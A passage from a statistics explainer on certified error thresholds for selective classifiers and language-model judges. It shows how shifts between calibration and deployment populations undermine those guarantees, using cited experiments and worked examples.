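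With 200 accepted cases, the test of the 12% limit allows only 17 errors, while the point estimate allows 20, because 200 cases are too few to reliably distinguish a 10% error rate from a 12% one. An overshoot is also most likely to matter with a sample this small.

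## When the cases in use differ from the calibration cases

Every guarantee so far assumes that the calibration cases and the later cases come from the same population. A test on labelled data measures the error rate only for the population the data came from. If the classifier is then used on a different population, the threshold can be unsafe even if the test result was correct.

### A change in the mix

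Suppose a judge sees easy and hard comparisons and, with λ = 0.80, answers half of each kind. It is wrong on 4% of the easy ones it answers and 20% of the hard ones. In the calibration population 80% of comparisons are easy, so

R(λ) = 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%.

With 2,000 accepted cases and a 10% target, the exact test at δ = 0.10 allows 182 errors. The sample should contain about 144 (7.2%), so the threshold almost always passes, as it should. If half of the later comparisons are hard, the selective risk rises to 12%, although the judge's error rate within each group is unchanged. The risk exceeds the target once hard cases make up more than 37.5% of the total. A larger calibration set with the old mix would only give a more precise estimate of the 7.2% risk.

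The change in mix raises the risk less if hard cases get lower scores. If the judge answered 60% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, with the same error rates, its risk would rise only from 5.2% to 8%.

The problem also arises with calibrated scores. In the evenly spread example, λ = 0.80 has a selective risk of 10% because very confident answers offset those near the threshold, which are wrong almost 20% of the time. If later cases cluster just above 0.80, the risk approaches 20%. The cautious threshold λ = 1 − α = 0.90 keeps the risk at or below 10% however the scores are distributed, provided they stay calibrated.

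Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, changed the mix of school science questions between calibration and testing. They set thresholds on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. With a 10% target and δ = 0.05, the error rate exceeded the target in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. On random splits, it exceeded the target in 11%, 9% and 9% of trials. Hard questions were those on which the model itself had low confidence, and this definition might have produced the failures. But when another model's scores defined difficulty, the rates were still 31% to 39%.

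### The same data split at random and by group

In a cleaner comparison, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases with overall error rates from 5% to 45%, and also varied how well the score separated errors from right answers. In the random version, all six groups supplied both calibration and test cases. In the grouped version, three groups supplied the calibration cases and the other three the test cases. The table shows how often the test error rate exceeded the target in 100 runs with δ = 0.10. Coverage for the 10% target is in brackets. The last column is for a precaution discussed below.

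| Rule and target | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 10% | 0% (64%) | 27% (62%) | 1% (2%) |
| Clopper–Pearson, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting bound, 10% | 0% (56%) | 16% (53%) | 0% (2%) |
| Betting bound, 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Point estimate, 10% | 49% (80%) | 49% (83%) | 22% (61%) |

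Across all targets, the certified rules missed the target in at most 1% of random runs and in 9% to 30% of grouped runs. The rates at the 5% target are too close to δ to count as failures, but the 95% interval for the 27% rate is 19% to 37%. The bounds and the code were the same in both versions, so the higher miss rates must come from the change of groups.

Grouping did no harm to the point-estimate rule, probably because the mismatch it creates is as likely to help as to hurt. If the groups are assigned at random, a run that calibrates on easier groups and tests on harder ones is as likely as the reverse. The rule was already missing about half the time, so its miss rate stays about the same. The misses are probably larger, but Zhou and Wang report only how often they happen.

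The same argument suggests that more labels from the same three groups would make the certified rules miss *more* often. Their margin covers sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows, while the difference between the groups stays the same. With unlimited labels, a certified rule would choose nearly the same threshold as the point-estimate rule and miss about as often. In real use the mismatch may not be symmetric, and if cases only get harder over time, both rules could miss nearly always.

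### The hardest groups

In the image-forensics experiment, Zhou and Wang calibrated on real photographs and fakes from four generators, then tested on real photographs and fakes from three other generators. With a 20% error limit, the Clopper–Pearson rule exceeded the limit in 6% of runs, within the permitted 10%.

That average hides a sharp difference between runs. Over 100 runs, the outcome depended on how many of the three hardest generators (VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5) were in the test set:

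| Hardest generators held out | Runs over the 20% limit |
|---|---|
| None or one | 0% |
| Two | 21% |
| All three | 100% |

The low overall rate does not protect a user who encounters all three of the hardest generators for the first time. The machine-sound data had a similar problem with valves. With a 40% limit and one of the scoring methods, the rule failed in 63% of the grouped runs that had valves in the test set and in none of the others.

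The last column of the first table gives the results of the precaution described earlier, which is to use the strictest of the groups' separate thresholds. This reduced the Clopper–Pearson rule's misses to between 0% and 7%, but it also cut coverage from 62% to 2% at the 10% target and from 90% to 28% at the 20% target.

Part of that loss of coverage comes from correcting for many thresholds. Each group had 200 calibration cases, and δ was divided among three groups and 200 thresholds, so certifying a 10% error target required at least 83 accepted cases in every group, even with no errors. Fixed-sequence testing within each group would reduce that minimum to 33. This might recover some coverage, though the hardest group would still determine the threshold.

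The precaution also doesn't guarantee the error rate for new groups. Suppose the three calibration groups are a random sample, and we have unlimited labels and so know the exact threshold each one needs. A fourth group is as likely as any of these three to need the strictest threshold, so the chance that the chosen threshold is too lenient for it is one in four. Reducing this chance to 10% takes nine calibration groups, however many cases each contains. A user who expects new hospitals or new generators should therefore probably label cases from more groups before labelling more cases per group.

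Setting a separate threshold for each group works much better when the groups that appear in use are already in the calibration set and the system can recognise them. If every group meets the target, so does any mix of them. When Salem and colleagues gave each difficulty level its own threshold, the misses for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero.

### Judging chatbots that were not in the calibration set

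Jung and colleagues report a much better result for their cascade of language-model judges. They divided the ChatArena comparisons into two sets with no chatbot in common, then calibrated on one set and tested on the other, 1,000 times.

| Target agreement | Mean agreement | Coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
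| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The first row is not very informative, because the judges could meet a 70% target without abstaining. In the other rows, success stayed above 90%. At the 85% target, coverage was about eight percentage points lower than with ordinary random splits.

Unseen chatbots may do less harm than unseen image generators because the shift was milder. Both sets contain questions from the same platform's users, and if each contains many chatbots, the differences between chatbots partly average out. Zhou and Wang's test sets had only three new groups, and the detector's accuracy varied widely across those groups.

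However, a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it reads. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Its accuracy was measured with Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.40. A calibration set with only Qwen's biology answers would be a poor guide to the judge's errors on Gemma's.

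Jung and colleagues' table has the same kind of mismatch as the cascade's main results. At the 90% target, mean agreement is only 0.1 percentage points above the target, yet 90.7% of runs reach it. If agreement were roughly normally distributed, its standard deviation would have to be about 0.08 points. Even if all 5,200 ChatArena comparisons were in the test set, 31.8% coverage would give about 1,650 answered cases, and sampling error alone would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Reusing one fixed test set in every run would remove that variation, but the threshold would still vary. With 500 calibration cases, about 160 are accepted, and agreement among that many has a standard deviation of around 2.4 points. The table is therefore only weak evidence that the guarantee still holds when the chatbots change.

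### Shifted images

Despite its name, ShiftGuard has no results on shifted images. Gogulapati wrote code to corrupt the photographs but ran no experiments with it, and states that the certificates don't extend to shifted data.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to small photographs in 100 classes, with a 15% error target. The thresholds kept their guarantee on ordinary test images but began to lose it as image corruption increased. Those set with a larger δ failed first, because a smaller δ leaves a larger margin. That margin can happen to offset a mild shift, but nobody can tell in advance how large a shift it will offset.

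Corruption can also make a system abstain more without making its remaining answers reliable. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set thresholds for conformal prediction sets on clean images and applied them to corrupted ones. Under the most severe loss of contrast, 75.7% of the sets were empty, which amounts to abstaining. Only 5.3% of all sets contained the right label, so about four in five of the non-empty sets were wrong. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" as shift grows, in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital system.

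The effect of a shift also depends on its direction. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a threshold set on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, made language models answer too often on PopQA, another set of factual questions. When the threshold was set on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the models abstained too often.

### Correcting for a known shift

If only the mix of cases has changed, and the user knows each group's new share, the old labels can still be useful. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share. In the example with easy and hard comparisons, hard cases go from 20% to 50% and get a weight of 2.5, while easy ones go from 80% to 50% and get 0.625. The weighted risk is 0.8 × 0.625 × 4% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12%, which is the true risk for the new mix.

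The weights are usually unknown. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where a user needs both an error limit and a minimum coverage. It proves that if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both for every possible shift, however much data it has. In 1,024 simulated settings, the paper's method issued certificates in 583 when given the weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. All of those certificates held. When the questions shifted from Wikipedia articles to news, the method issued no certificates.

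Weighting also can't help if the error rate within each group changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using one prompt and then asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step. The error rate among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold with labels from the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A more formal wording of the prompt made almost no difference, so a user can't easily guess which changes matter.

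Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated scores in a new domain from labelled cases in the old domain and unlabelled cases in the new one. This is because two domains can have identical inputs and scores but different right answers, and only labels distinguish them.

### Finding out which problem it is

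Zhou and Wang recommend running a random split of the same data alongside any test on new groups. If a certified rule exceeds its error target too often even on random splits, the fault lies in the bound, the search over thresholds or the measurement. If it does so only on the grouped split, the population has changed.

Salem and colleagues' results show why the control is useful. Their rule missed its error target in 9% to 11% of random splits, although δ was 5%. They attribute this to the Clopper–Pearson bound being loose with few calibration cases, but that bound is valid at any sample size, and a looser bound would cause fewer misses. It is more likely that the misses arose because they tried 100 thresholds and took the most lenient one that passed, without correcting for the search, and because the test sets were noisy. So only part of the 47% for Qwen3-4B is due to the change in mix.

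In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, even less of the failure rate can be attributed to the shift. A certified rule exceeded its error limit in 11% to 44% of splits that held out whole diseases, and in 13% to 23% of random splits, which served as the control. Noise in the test half could account for much of the failure rate in the random splits.

A random split can't show whether next year's cases will resemble this year's, so the user needs labels from the cases now in use. Labelling 200 recently answered cases and repeating the exact test on them is a fairly good check on an old threshold. With a 10% target, the test would nearly always fail a threshold whose true risk had risen to 12%, but, as shown earlier, it also fails many thresholds that are still safe.
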